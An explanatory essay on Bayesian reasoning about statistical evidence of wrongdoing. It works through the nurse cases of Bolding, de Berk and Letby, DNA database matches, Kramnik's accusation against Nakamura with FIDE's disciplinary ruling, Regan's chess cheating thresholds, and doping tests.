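Choosing the period after looking at the data requires an adjustment to the probability. If 1,000 events fall at random in a year, the chance of 8 or more on a particular day is below 1%, but there is a 93% chance that at least one day has that many. An investigator who picks out the worst day and quotes the 1% is wrongly using the probability for a day chosen in advance.

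### Deaths that follow the duty roster

A confounder, something associated with both the suspect's presence and the deaths, may produce a run of deaths too extreme for chance even when there was no murder. In one hospital that Green and colleagues describe, most deaths happened in the morning, when most nurses were also at work. Most full-time, fully qualified nurses there would therefore see more deaths on duty than occurred while they were off. Conscientious nurses may look even more suspicious, because they check on patients more often and so discover deaths that a careless colleague would leave for the next shift to find.

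Sometimes deaths rise for reasons that have nothing to do with the staff. Investigators in Toronto suspected a nurse over a cluster of baby deaths that may have come from new artificial latex products in feeding tubes and bottles. On an English neonatal ward, the death rate rose on the date the hospital changed its milk formula supplier.

An invented example in the report's appendix shows how much a confounder can matter. Investigators find 16 suspicious deaths, 10 of them during one nurse's shifts. If they ignore the time of day, the p-value is 0.017, which looks incriminating. After they adjust for the higher death rate in the mornings, it rises to 0.378. But investigators can't adjust for a cause that nobody has thought of, and hospital managers may more readily suspect a bad nurse than a bad staffing decision of their own. The report therefore recommends that a panel of experts independent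 of both the hospital and the suspect guide the investigation.

### How small biases change the Bayes factor

The decision about which deaths are suspicious may depend on who was on duty. In an experiment by Dror and colleagues, forensic pathologists read about a child's death. They were more likely to call it homicide if they were told that the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. A pathologist who knows which nurse is under suspicion may likewise call deaths suspicious more readily among that nurse's patients and less readily among everyone else's.

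Green and colleagues use the example of an innocent nurse to show how knowing about a suspect can bias experts' judgments. A ward treats 1,000 patients a year, and 100 of them die. In the year after the nurse joins, 200 die because the patients are sicker or the staffing is worse. Unbiased experts would call 10% of the deaths in each year suspicious, or 10 deaths before the nurse joined and 20 after. Experts who know about the suspect call 5% of the earlier deaths and 15% of the later ones suspicious, or 5 deaths and 30. Their bias raises the relative risk of a suspicious death (the later rate divided by the earlier one) from 2 to 6.

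The report gives p-values for this example, but a Bayes factor also needs an assumption about what a killer would do. Suppose a killer would have made suspicious deaths four times as frequent as before. Each suspicious death would then have a 4 in 5 chance of falling in the second year, compared with 1 in 2 if nothing had changed. For the biased counts of 5 and 30:

B = (0.8³⁰ × 0.2⁵) / 0.5³⁵ ≈ 13,600

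For the unbiased counts of 10 and 20:

B = (0.8²⁰ × 0.2¹⁰) / 0.5³⁰ ≈ 1.3

The second figure is still too high, because it is based on the assumption that deaths on the ward would not have increased if the nurse were innocent. If sicker patients alone would have doubled the deaths, each suspicious death has a 2 in 3 chance of falling in the second year even if the nurse is innocent, and B drops to 0.23.

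| Analysis | Bayes factor | Probability of guilt, prior 1 in 1,000,000 | Probability of guilt, prior 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased counts | 13,600 | 1.3% | 99.3% |
| Unbiased counts | 1.3 | 1 in 790,000 | 1.3% |
| Unbiased counts, allowing for sicker patients | 0.23 | 1 in 4.3 million | 0.2% |

The experts added 10 deaths to one list and removed 5 from the other, out of 300, and the Bayes factor rose ten-thousandfold. A panel with a prior of 1 in 100 would be almost certain that an innocent nurse was a murderer. The size of the effect depends on the assumption that a killer would have quadrupled the suspicious deaths. If a killer would have doubled them, the Bayes factor is about 740 with the biased counts and 5.5 with the unbiased counts. With a sixfold increase, the corresponding values are about 20,000 and 0.17.

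A court could use even the biased counts if it knew the size of the bias, but in a real case nobody does. If the experts were three times as ready to call a death suspicious after the nurse arrived, and deaths had doubled for other reasons, we would expect exactly the observed ratio of 6 to 1 even if the nurse were innocent, and the Bayes factor would be about 0.4.

The report's p-values understate the problem. They are 0.0068 for the biased counts and 0.59 for the unbiased ones, but they are based on suspicious deaths as a share of all deaths, while the report's relative risks are per patient. Calculated per patient, the p-value for the biased counts is about 1 in 100,000.

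Green and colleagues recommend blinding as the remedy. A lead investigator knows the whole case, but the toxicologists who test the samples don't know which patients the suspect could have reached. Pathologists record the cause and manner of each death before they learn whether the suspect had access to the patient.

### Three nurses in court

Jane Bolding was a nurse in an intensive care unit in Maryland. Evidence suggested that 57 patients had cardiac arrests while Bolding was the primary nurse on duty, and that no other nurse had more than five such patients in a comparable period. Epidemiologists calculated that Bolding's patients were 47.5 times as likely to have a cardiac arrest as other nurses' patients. One of them testified that the probability of so many arrests happening by chance was "about one in 100 trillion".

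The error was to treat chance and murder as the only explanations. A figure of 1 in 100 trillion can rule out the hypothesis that all the nurses' patients were at equal risk, but it doesn't show why the risks differed. Suppose 1 innocent nurse in 10,000 would have a record like this for some reason such as looking after the sickest patients. The Bayes factor for murder then can't exceed 10,000, whatever the p-value.

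Prosecutors had little other evidence. The judge had excluded an alleged confession, which Bolding had retracted, because the police obtained it through illegal coercion. In 1988 the judge, sitting without a jury, acquitted Bolding and said that the state had at most placed the nurse at the scene.

Dutch judges came to the opposite decision about Lucia de Berk, a children's nurse. They convicted her of four murders in 2003 and of seven on appeal in 2004, along with three attempted murders each time. *Statistics and Serial Killer Nurses* (2021) reproduces the duty rosters. On one ward, de Berk worked 142 of the 1,029 shifts, and all 8 incidents happened during her shifts. On two others, she was present for 1 of 5 incidents and 5 of 14. A criminologist told the trial court that the probability of this pattern arising by chance was 1 in 342 million.

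That figure came from multiplying three p-values, one for each ward, and the product of p-values is not itself a p-value. Three completely unremarkable results with p-values of 0.5 have a product of 0.125, but chance alone gives a product that low about 66% of the time. If x is the product of three independent p-values, the correct combined probability is:

x × (1 + L + L²/2), where L = −ln x

For 1 in 342 million, this gives about 1 in 1.6 million, so the multiplication exaggerated the evidence about 200-fold. Biased data collection and an unrealistic model accounted for more of the error. Green and colleagues report that the true probability may have been as high as 1 in 25 once these are also taken into account. After one child's sudden death, hospital officials went back and identified other deaths and resuscitations on de Berk's shifts as suspicious. If they had overlooked one incident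 on a colleague's shift, the pattern on the first ward would be about eight times more probable by chance.

The judges had asked de Berk to explain the deaths, and de Berk couldn't. Independent experts later found several possible causes, including a decision to move babies with genetic defects from intensive care to de Berk's ward. Prakken (2021), in *Recognising and Avoiding Fallacies in Interpreting Statistical Evidence*, adds that the judges and prosecutors had badly misinterpreted the criminologist's probability. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010.

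Lucy Letby's convictions stand. English juries found the former neonatal nurse guilty of seven murders and, over two trials, eight attempted murders. Chronicle.lu's *Final Lucy Letby Baby Murders Report Due Amid Conviction Questions* (2026) reports that Letby has lost an attempt to overturn the convictions and that her only remaining route is the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which examines possible miscarriages of justice. The commission received a preliminary application in February 2025, according to its *Chair’s statement on Lucy Letby application review*. In July 2026 it directed the Metropolitan Police to look into one aspect of the original investigation, and Hits Radio's *‘One specific aspect’ of Lucy Letby convictions being looked at* quotes the force as saying that this work is continuing. A separate public inquiry, which did not reconsider the verdicts, reported in September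 2026 on how the hospital had failed to protect the babies. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS statement on the statistical aspects of the Lucy Letby case* acknowledges that some of the society's members have raised concerns about the statistics, but does not name them or take a position on the convictions.

### Counting the same anomaly twice

If an anomaly has already raised the prior, it can't be counted again in the Bayes factor. In the examination hall example, suppose a panel member assumes the examiners wouldn't accuse a candidate without good grounds, and so starts from a prior of 50%. On hearing about the flag, the panel member multiplies the odds by 2,000 and gets a 99.95% probability of guilt. But the flag was the examiners' only ground, so it has been counted twice. Starting from the base rate of 1 in 1,000 and counting the flag once gives a probability of about 67%.

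The panel member could have avoided this by asking what they would have thought of the candidate if the test had never been run. Anything that would still have raised their suspicion, such as an invigilator's report made before the results, belongs in the prior.

The same rule applies when suspicion starts with part of the data. If eight deaths in the spring first drew attention to a nurse, investigators can either start from the base rate and count the whole year's deaths, or start from the odds after the spring and count only the deaths since. They can't start from the raised odds and count the whole year, because that would count the spring deaths twice.

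Double counting is harder to notice when an expert's opinion already includes evidence that the court will also consider separately. Suppose a patient's medical findings are twice as probable under homicide as under natural death, and the suspected nurse's presence raises the odds of homicide by a further factor of 20. A pathologist who knows about the nurse may let both influence the opinion, giving a combined factor of 40. If the court then multiplies by 20 again for the duty roster, it gets 800 instead of 40. Green and colleagues warn of this danger and say that the court should be the one to consider the context.

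Some commentators on the child-death experiment defended the pathologists, arguing that information about a child and its carer is relevant to how the child died. Even if the information is relevant, a court that also hears it from other witnesses would count it twice.

### Suspects from a DNA database

Forensic statisticians have had a similar argument about suspects whom the police find by searching a DNA database. Suppose 10 million people could have left a stain at a crime scene, and its DNA profile occurs in 1 person in a million. The police search a database of 100,000 of those people and find exactly one match. Is this match weaker evidence than a match with someone they already suspected?

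Suppose investigators search a database of 100,000 people for a DNA profile with a match probability of 1 in a million, and one person matches. In 1996 the US National Research Council recommended multiplying the match probability by the size of the database, because the search gave 100,000 people a chance to match by accident. This raises the probability to 1 in 10 and lowers the Bayes factor from a million to 10. The statisticians David Balding and Peter Donnelly argued in the same year that the match is, if anything, slightly stronger evidence after a search, because the search also excluded 99,999 other people.

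The two Bayes factors are for different hypotheses. Balding and Donnelly's Bayes factor of about 1.01 million is for the hypothesis that this particular person left the stain, which has prior odds of about 1 to 10 million. The factor of 10 is for the hypothesis that someone in the database left it, which has prior odds of 1 to 99 because the database holds 1% of the possible sources. Only one person in the database matches, so the two hypotheses are equivalent after the search, and both calculations give a probability of about 9.2%. If the police had tested one person at random and found a match, the probability would have been 9.1%.

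Combining the prior from one approach with the Bayes factor from the other gives absurd results. Prior odds of guilt of 1 to 10 million with a Bayes factor of 10 give posterior odds of 1 to 1 million, which corrects for the search twice. Prior odds of 1 to 99 with a Bayes factor of a million give about 10,000 to 1 in favour of guilt.

Balding and Donnelly make the stronger argument about what the match proves. If the database held all 10 million people who could have left the stain, the only person who matched would have to be the source, unless the laboratory had made a mistake. The council's method would instead give a Bayes factor of 0.1, which treats the match as evidence of innocence. The council's figure is still a useful warning to a jury that might otherwise hear "one in a million" and forget the prior.

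The main weakness of many such cases is the lack of other evidence. Police arrested Denis Adams in England in 1993 for another offence and found that his DNA matched semen from a 1991 rape. According to Prakken, the victim had failed to recognise Adams in a line-up, and his girlfriend provided an alibi. The jury convicted him. The prosecution put the match probability at 1 in 200 million and the defence at 1 in 2 million. If 10 million men could have committed the crime, the expected number of innocent matches would be about five using the defence's figure and about 0.05 using the prosecution's.

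The comparison with hospitals is limited because somebody certainly left the stain, whereas there may be no killer among the nurses. If one of 1,000 nurses is known to have killed a patient, clearing 999 of them proves that the last one did it. If there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that one of them is a killer, each starts with a prior of 1 in 10 million. Clearing 999 then leaves the last nurse's probability of guilt at about 1 in 10 million, because most likely nobody killed anyone.

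## A worked case: the accusation over Hikaru Nakamura's winning streak

A chess player, like a nurse, can come under suspicion because of one extreme stretch in a long record. In November 2023 Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, questioned a run of 46 games in which Hikaru Nakamura, a five-time United States champion, had won 45 and drawn one. In these blitz games on Chess.com, each player had three minutes for all their moves. Experts who later reviewed Nakamura's streaks for FIDE, the International Chess Federation, agreed that the streaks were fully consistent with normal human play, according to the FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission's *Decision Case no. 12/2025* (2026).

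*Kramnik vs Nakamura* (Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov, 2024) uses Bayes' rule to estimate a 99.6% probability that Nakamura did not cheat. Its conclusion that cheating is improbable is well supported, but the 99.6% figure is unreliable.

### From ratings to a probability of innocence

Chess ratings estimate players' strength from their past results. Under the Elo formula, a player rated d points above an opponent has odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 in their favour. Nakamura's rating was 3300 and, by Kramnik's figures, his opponents averaged 2933. Maharaj and colleagues use a gap of 366 points, which gives odds of about 8.2 to 1, or a win probability of 0.8916.

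They then assume that every game had this win probability and that the games were independent. The probability of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is:

P(E | I) = 46 × 0.8916⁴⁵ × 0.1084 ≈ 0.0286

Finally, they assume that a cheater would certainly have produced this score, so P(E | G) is 1 and the Bayes factor for guilt is 1/0.0286, or about 35. Their prior probability of guilt is 1 in 10,000, a figure from Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world champion and FIDE's deputy president. The posterior odds are about 286 to 1 in favour of innocence, or a 99.65% probability that Nakamura did not cheat.

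Maharaj and colleagues accuse Kramnik of the prosecutor's fallacy because he argued only from the improbability of the streak. On their figures, someone who mistook 0.0286 for the probability of innocence would understate that probability by a factor of about 35.

### How far the answer depends on Anand's figure

Maharaj and colleagues also try a prior probability of cheating of 1 in 500, which lowers the probability of innocence to 93.5%. At 1 in 100, it is about 74%. Using Chess.com's estimate that fewer than 0.14% of its players ever cheat would give about 95%. To be 95% sure of guilt, a panel would need a prior of about 35%, so it would have to suspect Nakamura strongly before hearing about the streak.

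It isn't clear whether Anand's figure refers to players or games. The *Hindustan Times* headline quoted him as saying, "Online, it must be 1 in 10,000. But there are millions of games". Maharaj and colleagues take this to mean one cheat per 10,000 players. *Did a US Chess Champion Cheat?*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Polson teaches, takes it to mean one game in 10,000.

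The rate of cheating per player can be much higher than the rate per game. If 1 game in 10,000 involves cheating and each cheat gets help in 1% of their games, then 1 player in 100 is a cheat. But 1 in 100 is the wrong prior to combine with a Bayes factor of 35, because occasional help would hardly affect a run of 46 games. The right prior is the probability that the player cheated throughout the run. The rate per player gives that probability only if cheats never play honestly, and the rate per game gives it only if cheating comes in long unbroken sessions.

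Anand was also describing his impression of online chess as a whole. Maharaj and colleagues argue that cheating is rare among top players because they have reputations to lose. That is plausible, but the paper offers no data for it.

### How the paper presents its result

The paper's graph shows the probability of innocence rising from 74% to about 98% as the prior probability of cheating falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2,000. The headline prior of 1 in 10,000, which gives 99.6%, is beyond the right-hand edge, so readers can't see on the graph how it compares with the other values. The graph also omits priors higher than 1 in 100. At 1 in 20, the probability of innocence would be about 35%.

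The abstract gives the probability of innocence under Anand's prior as 99.6%, but the discussion gives it as 99.9%, which would require a prior of about 1 in 35,000. The paper also mislabels two quantities. Maharaj and colleagues define the "odds of guilt" as the probability of innocence divided by the probability of guilt, and so report posterior odds of guilt of 286. A journalist who copied that phrase would be reporting that Nakamura almost certainly cheated, the opposite of the paper's result. In the calculation for 1 in 500, they write the probability of guilt as P(G | I), the probability of guilt given innocence, which is zero by definition.

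Chicago Booth tells lay readers that the probability of innocence was about 98% at a prior of 1 in 1,500 and lower at 1 in 500. It doesn't give the figure for 1 in 500, which is 93.5%, or mention a prior of 1 in 100. On the paper's figures, innocence is more probable than guilt at any prior below 1 in 36. But the probability of guilt rises about 75-fold, from 0.35% to 26%, as the prior rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100.

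### What a cheat would have scored

Assuming that a cheat would certainly have produced this streak strengthens the case against Nakamura. Real cheats sometimes lose on time, get help in only some of their games, or lose on purpose to avoid attention. Each of these possibilities lowers P(E | G) and therefore the Bayes factor, so 35 is an upper limit if the 0.0286 figure is right.

The limit is also higher than any simple model of a cheat would give. Suppose a cheat wins each game independently with a fixed probability. The probability of exactly 45 wins in 46 games is then at most 37%, which occurs when the chance of winning each game is 45/46. Even that cheat would often win all 46 or only 44. Dividing 0.37 by 0.0286 gives a Bayes factor of 13, so a 95% probability of guilt would require a prior of about 59%. Maharaj and colleagues could have used this to strengthen their case for innocence.

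### How improbable the streak was

Other assumptions in the paper favour Nakamura, and their effect is larger. The Elo formula gives an expected score, in which a draw counts as half a win, but Maharaj and colleagues use it as the probability of winning. If 5% of the games are drawn, an expected score of 0.8916 means a win probability of about 0.867. Their formula also treats a draw and a loss alike, so the 0.0286 includes the chance of 45 wins and a loss, a less impressive result. With 5% draws, the probability of 45 wins and a draw is about 0.0037, about an eighth of the paper's figure.

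More detailed models confirm that 0.0286 is too high. *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess* (Rosenthal, 2025) estimates win and draw probabilities from 293,047 games by seven leading players, allowing for the rating gap in each game and the small advantage of moving first. Chess.com's chief executive requested the analysis, and the company supplied the data. Rosenthal calculated that the probability of doing at least as well as Nakamura did (46 wins, or 45 wins and a draw) was 1 in 231 in a model based only on three-minute games and 1 in 521 in one based on games at all speeds.

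These figures raise the upper limit on the Bayes factor from 35 to 231 or 521. The table gives the lowest probability of innocence for each combination, still assuming that a cheat would certainly have had such a run.

| Prior probability of cheating | Streak probability 0.0286 | Streak probability 1 in 231 | Streak probability 1 in 521 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.7% | 97.7% | 95.0% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 98.3% | 89.6% | 79.3% |
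| 1 in 500 | 93.5% | 68.4% | 48.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 73.9% | 30.0% | 16.0% |

A sensitivity analysis that varies only the prior covers just one column of this table. Maharaj and colleagues discussed the streak probability, but mostly to argue that their figure was reasonable or too low. They suggested, for example, that players who have just lost tend to play worse, which would make winning streaks more common. Rosenthal tested this on all 57,421 of Nakamura's recorded Chess.com games and found almost no correlation between the results of successive games after allowing for the ratings.

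The low figures in the right-hand columns would be worrying if Kramnik had named these 46 games before Nakamura played them.

### The likelihood principle and the chosen streak

Nakamura replied that Kramnik had cherry-picked 46 games out of more than 3,500. Maharaj and colleagues reject this reply because they think it violates the likelihood principle. Under that principle, all the evidence from an experiment is in the likelihood function, which gives the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis, so the rule for deciding when to stop collecting data is irrelevant.

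They are right about stopping rules. Suppose an investigator records every game a player plays, stops as soon as a suspicious run appears, and reports the whole record. The probability of that record under each hypothesis is the same as if the investigator had planned from the start to stop at that game, so the Bayes factor is the same.

Picking out a run differs from stopping early because it discards data. An investigator who stops early still reports every game up to that point, including the losses, but someone who reports only the best run of 46 games leaves out more than 3,400 others. The likelihood principle applies to all the observed data, including those games. If the accuser reports only the best run, the relevant likelihood is the probability that a player's best run would be this good.

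A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In 3,500 games there are 76 separate blocks of 46. Suppose the opponents were equally strong throughout, and use the paper's own figure of 0.0286 for each block. The probability that an honest player would have at least one block with 45 wins is then:

1 − (1 − 0.0286)⁷⁶ ≈ 0.89

If an accuser would have complained about any such block, the Bayes factor is therefore at most 1/0.89, or about 1.1. With Rosenthal's 1 in 231, the probability is 0.28 and the limit is about 3.6. At a prior probability of cheating of 1 in 100, lowering the limit from 231 to 3.6 raises the minimum probability of innocence from 30% to 96.5%. The true limits are even lower, because a run can also start in one block and end in the next.

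Applying the likelihood principle to all 3,500 games gives a similar answer. Suppose the guilt hypothesis is that a player cheated in exactly one of the 76 blocks, that each block was equally likely to be the one, and that cheating always produces 45 wins. Any block without that score is then ruled out as the one where the player cheated. If only one block has that score, the Bayes factor for guilt is 35/76, or about 0.46. This is weak evidence of innocence, because we would expect an honest player to have about two such blocks.

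The full Bayes factor of 35 is correct only for the hypothesis that the player cheated in this particular block, and the prior for that is 76 times lower than the prior for cheating in some block. As in the DNA database dispute, the correction can go into either the prior or the Bayes factor. Maharaj and colleagues leave it out of both, because they combine a prior for being a cheat with a Bayes factor for one chosen run. By dismissing Nakamura's reply, they made their own case for his innocence weaker than it should have been.

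Rosenthal allowed for the selection by simulating Nakamura's whole record 10,000 times, using the actual ratings in every game and assuming honest play. The most improbable streak in the real record was a run of 41 games in March 2020, with a probability of 1 in 6,943. In 45% of the simulations, there was a streak at least that improbable. The 46-game streak Kramnik cited was the eleventh most improbable, or the sixth when Rosenthal counted only three-minute games.

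Kramnik objected that Rosenthal had mixed games at different speeds and had included Nakamura's own results when fitting the model. Rosenthal repeated the analysis for three-minute games, and 46% of simulations had a streak at least as improbable as the most extreme one in Nakamura's real record. Refitting the expected-score curve without Nakamura's games barely changed it.

A remaining limitation is that the simulations take Nakamura's ratings as given. If a player used a chess engine in every game, the rating would come to reflect the engine's help and the streaks would look normal, so a streak test can detect only cheating that comes and goes. Chess.com's news report, *Professor Finds Nakamura’s Winning Streaks Statistically Normal, Kramnik Dismisses It*, notes that Rosenthal presented the work as a study of unlikely streaks, not of online cheating in general. The 45% is a p-value, not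 a probability of innocence. If an honest player has a 45% chance of a streak this extreme, having one can multiply the odds of guilt by at most about 2.2.

Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, propose a test for cheating that can be updated after every game. The test starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each game by a number that averages at most 1 for honest players. By Ville's inequality, an honest player's score has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 1,000, however long the test runs. This guarantee fails if someone restarts the score at the beginning of each good run. In simulations, the test caught 98% of blatant cheats but hardly any subtle ones.

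### What FIDE decided about public accusations

Kramnik also published statistics about other players. In November 2025 FIDE filed a complaint with its Ethics & Disciplinary Commission over his repeated public allegations against two grandmasters, David Navara and Daniel Naroditsky, who had died the month before. FIDE's Fair Play Commission added a complaint that also covered Nakamura.

The Fair Play Commission had asked several experts to review Kramnik's claims. One, the grandmaster Smerdon, applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found that their streaks were normal. Another, Kenneth Regan, found no evidence of cheating by Nakamura or Naroditsky in Titled Tuesday, the site's weekly blitz event. Kramnik replied that he had accused nobody and had only published accurate statistics and asked for investigations. He also objected that the experts had misdescribed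 his method, which is meant to detect "overperforming streaks", not just winning streaks.

In July 2026, a three-member chamber of the FIDE Ethics & Disciplinary Commission found, by a majority, that Kramnik had made unjustified and reckless accusations. The chamber declined to rule that his method was unreliable, because he had not fully disclosed it and the experts had seen only fragments. The majority asked whether Kramnik had objectively reasonable and verifiable grounds, not whether his suspicions were true. Under this test, an accuser who keeps a method secret may stop others from refuting it, but is also left without verifiable grounds.

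The majority held that an accusation of cheating need not be explicit. Repeatedly linking named players to suspicious results and inviting readers to draw conclusions can be enough. It also held that an accuser needs sufficient grounds relating to the particular player, not just general concerns about online cheating. A high base rate of cheating would therefore not justify an accusation by itself, just as one spectator at a show could not be convicted merely because almost nobody had paid. An analysis that justified a private inquiry would not necessarily justify publication either, since FIDE has confidential procedures for reporting suspicions.

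The chamber's chair, Khaled Arfa, dissented on these charges. Arfa argued that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation, and that Kramnik had acceptable grounds for suspicion because the experts had not refuted his method and other leading players had voiced similar concerns. The point about other players is statistically weak. Their general complaints about online cheating might justify assuming a higher base rate, but they are not evidence about any one person's games. Arfa's objection about publication is harder to answer, because the majority's rule could also deter a careful researcher from publishing named data.

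All three members found Kramnik guilty of cyberbullying and of failing in his duties as a role model, but a majority cleared him of other charges, including one concerning integrity and honesty. They banned him for two years, with the second year suspended, and ordered him to do 12 months of unpaid service to chess. FIDE stressed in its summary that the findings concerned how Kramnik had made his allegations public, not whether his method was scientifically valid.

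Kramnik appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. In November the Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported that the court had set the hearing for 4 December 2026 and that Kramnik was also suing FIDE in Lausanne for about $675,000 in damages (*Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE*, 2026).

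## How probable guilt must be before an accusation

In the Kramnik case, the majority of the FIDE chamber asked whether an accuser had reasonable grounds. When the grounds are statistical, someone has to decide how probable guilt must be before anyone acts on it. That threshold depends on how much harm would come from acting against an innocent person and from failing to act against a guilty one.

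### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

An accuser can go wrong by accusing an innocent person or by missing an offender. Let F be the cost of a false accusation and M the cost of a missed offender, each measured against making the right decision about that person. Accusing someone has an expected cost of P(I | E) × F, because it is a mistake only if the person is innocent. Leaving them alone has an expected cost of P(G | E) × M. Accusing is therefore the better choice when:

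P(G | E) / P(I | E) > F / M

If the examiners think that punishing an honest candidate is k times as bad as missing a copier, where k = F/M, they should punish only when the posterior odds of guilt exceed k, which means a probability above k/(k + 1). If k is 10, they need odds of more than 10 to 1, or a probability above about 91%. A flagged candidate's odds of guilt are about 2 to 1, so they shouldn't punish anyone on a flag alone.

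Combining this rule with the prior odds gives the Bayes factor an accuser needs:

B > k × P(I) / P(G)

If punishing an innocent person is 10 times as bad as letting a guilty one go, and the prior odds of guilt are 1 to 999, the Bayes factor B has to exceed 9,990, about five times the 2,000 that a flag provides. A flag therefore justifies punishment only if the prior odds are above 10/2,000, which means a prior probability of at least about 1 in 200.

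Nobody can measure F and M exactly, but an error in k often matters less than an error in the prior. Doubling k from 10 to 20 only doubles the Bayes factor required, while estimates of a base rate can differ a hundredfold. Anyone who sets a probability threshold implies a value of k, perhaps without meaning to. A panel that requires 95% treats a false accusation as 19 times as bad as a missed offender, and one that requires 99.5% treats it as 199 times as bad.

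### Looking closer, charging, sanctioning and publishing

"Accusation" covers several actions, and a mistake does more harm in some than in others. The cost ratios below are illustrative. The last column gives the smallest prior at which a flag would justify each action.

| Step | Cost ratio | Probability of guilt needed | Prior needed with a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the scripts by hand | 0.1 | 9% | about 1 in 20,000 |
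| Bring a private charge | 1 | 50% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| Impose a penalty | 10 | 91% | about 1 in 200 |
| Publish the name | 50 | 98% | about 1 in 41 |

On these figures, the examiners may investigate a flagged candidate and bring a charge, but they need more evidence before they impose a penalty. A private charge does an innocent candidate limited harm if the hearing is fair, because the candidate can answer it. Publishing the candidate's name requires the highest probability of guilt, because readers can still remember the name after an appeal has cancelled the penalty.

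A closer look is also worth more than the table shows, because it produces new evidence. Suppose it would find further signs of copying for 80% of copiers and 5% of honest candidates. Finding such signs would raise the odds that a flagged candidate copied from 2 to 1 to about 32 to 1, which is enough for a penalty. Finding none would lower the odds to about 0.4 to 1, and the examiners could drop the case.

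### Screening thousands of people

An organisation that tests everybody can predict how many innocent people it will flag:

expected false accusations = innocent people tested × false-positive rate

In the examination hall, the expected number of false flags is 9,990 × 0.0004, or about 4. A board that runs 100 such examinations a year should expect about 400 false flags, and it would get about as many if nobody copied. As misconduct becomes rarer, fewer guilty people are flagged, but the number of honest people flagged stays about the same.

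Repeated testing also raises each honest student's chance of being falsely flagged. If the chance is 1 in 2,500 per paper, a student who sits 40 papers has about a 1.6% chance of at least one false flag. A university that doesn't record how many tests each student has passed could easily mistake that flag for a 1-in-2,500 event.

### Kenneth Regan's thresholds for chess

Kenneth Regan, one of the experts who reviewed Kramnik's claims, has built a screening system for cheating in chess that takes base rates into account. In *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, Regan (2022) divides the work into two stages. The first compares a player's moves with a chess engine's and gives the player a score. Honest players should average 50, with a standard deviation of 5. A score of 65 is an amber alert, 70 is orange and 75 is red. Tournament officials use these alerts to decide where to look, and Regan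 draws no formal statistical conclusion from them.

The second stage uses the player's rating to estimate the probability of each legal move in each position. It then calculates a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the player did better than expected. An honest player reaches a z-score of 4 or more about once in 31,574 performances. Regan calls this figure the "face-value odds" and divides it by the rarity of cheating, which he put at 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 for in-person games and 1 in 50 to 1 in 100 for online games. The table applies this method to the lower prior in each range.

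| z-score | Honest performances this good | Odds of guilt in person (prior 1 in 10,000) | Odds of guilt online (prior 1 in 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 to 13 | 7 to 1 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,574 | 3 to 1 | 319 to 1 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 349 to 1 | 35,000 to 1 |

Regan interprets the Court of Arbitration for Sport's standard of "comfortable satisfaction" as a final probability of guilt of 99% to 99.9%, and prefers 99.5%. A z-score of 4 is therefore enough for online games, but Regan wants at least 5 for games played in person.

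Putting the prior into the threshold is right, but the odds in the table are too high for a player who only just reaches it. The 1 in 31,574 covers every honest score of 4 or more, so the method averages over everyone above the line, including blatant cheats with scores of 8. For a player who scored exactly 4, B is the probability of that score for a cheat divided by its probability for an honest player. If cheats' scores follow a normal curve with the same spread as honest players' but a higher mean, μ, then:

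B = e^(μz − μ²/2), which is at most e^(z²/2)

At a z-score of 4, this limit is about 3,000, less than a tenth of the face-value odds. The odds of guilt online are then at most 30 to 1, a probability of 97%, while the odds in person favour innocence by more than 3 to 1. At a z-score of 5, the odds of guilt in person are at most 27 to 1, or a probability of 96%. Reaching 99.5% in person would take a z-score of about 5.4.

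The method also assumes that every cheat would score this high. Regan considers a test that catches only 10% of cheats and argues that the odds stay the same, because such a test would also flag only a tenth as many honest players. That would be true if the test understated everyone's performance. But a test may also miss cheats because they take help on only a few moves, and honest players would still reach a z-score of 4 as often. Among 30,000 online players, of whom 2% cheat, the test would then flag about 60 cheats and 1 honest player, so the odds of guilt would be about 60 to 1 instead of Regan's 600 to 1.

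Regan accepts a lower z-score when there is physical evidence, such as a phone found on the player. In another of his examples, a phone rings in a bag under the player's chair. If 1,000 players a year make this mistake innocently, one of them will also reach a z-score of 4 about once in 31 years, which Regan treats as odds of roughly 30 to 1. But the odds also depend on how often a cheat leaves a phone in a bag and scores that high. If one cheat a year does, the odds are about 30 to 1, but if only one a decade does, they are about 3 to 1.

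A second kind of evidence can be more convincing than an enormous z-score. In a blog post, *Thirteen Sigma* (2013), Regan reported a z-score of 13 for a whole tournament of 66 games, which would occur by chance with a probability of about 1 in 10³⁸. A reader commented that an unnoticed flaw in the model, though improbable, was far more probable than that. But Regan also reported that a colleague had found six of the games to be identical, move for move, to games from a 2008 championship for computer programs, a match that no plausible flaw in his model could explain.

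### Doping tests

Anti-doping laboratories also screen large numbers of mostly unsuspected people. In 2008 the statistician Donald Berry criticised the science behind their tests in *Nature*, and part of the dispute was about conditional probability. But even a well-founded prior can't give the probability of guilt if nobody knows how valid the test is. *Can we trust doping tests?* (2011) discusses a case in which the test's unknown validity was the biggest problem.

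Bowers (2009), replying for the US Anti-Doping Agency in *The International Antidoping System and Why It Works*, accepts Berry's statistical reasoning but says Berry misunderstood the chemistry of steroids. In particular, laboratories run confirmation tests and look for several breakdown products of a drug, which greatly increases the likelihood ratio.

This is a good reply if the tests can't all fail for the same reason. If the first result came from an unusual natural hormone level, repeating the measurement will give the same result. Athletes divide their urine between two bottles. Testing the second bottle can expose a laboratory mix-up but not unusual body chemistry. A test that distinguishes synthetic from natural testosterone is much better confirmation, because a naturally high level shouldn't affect it.

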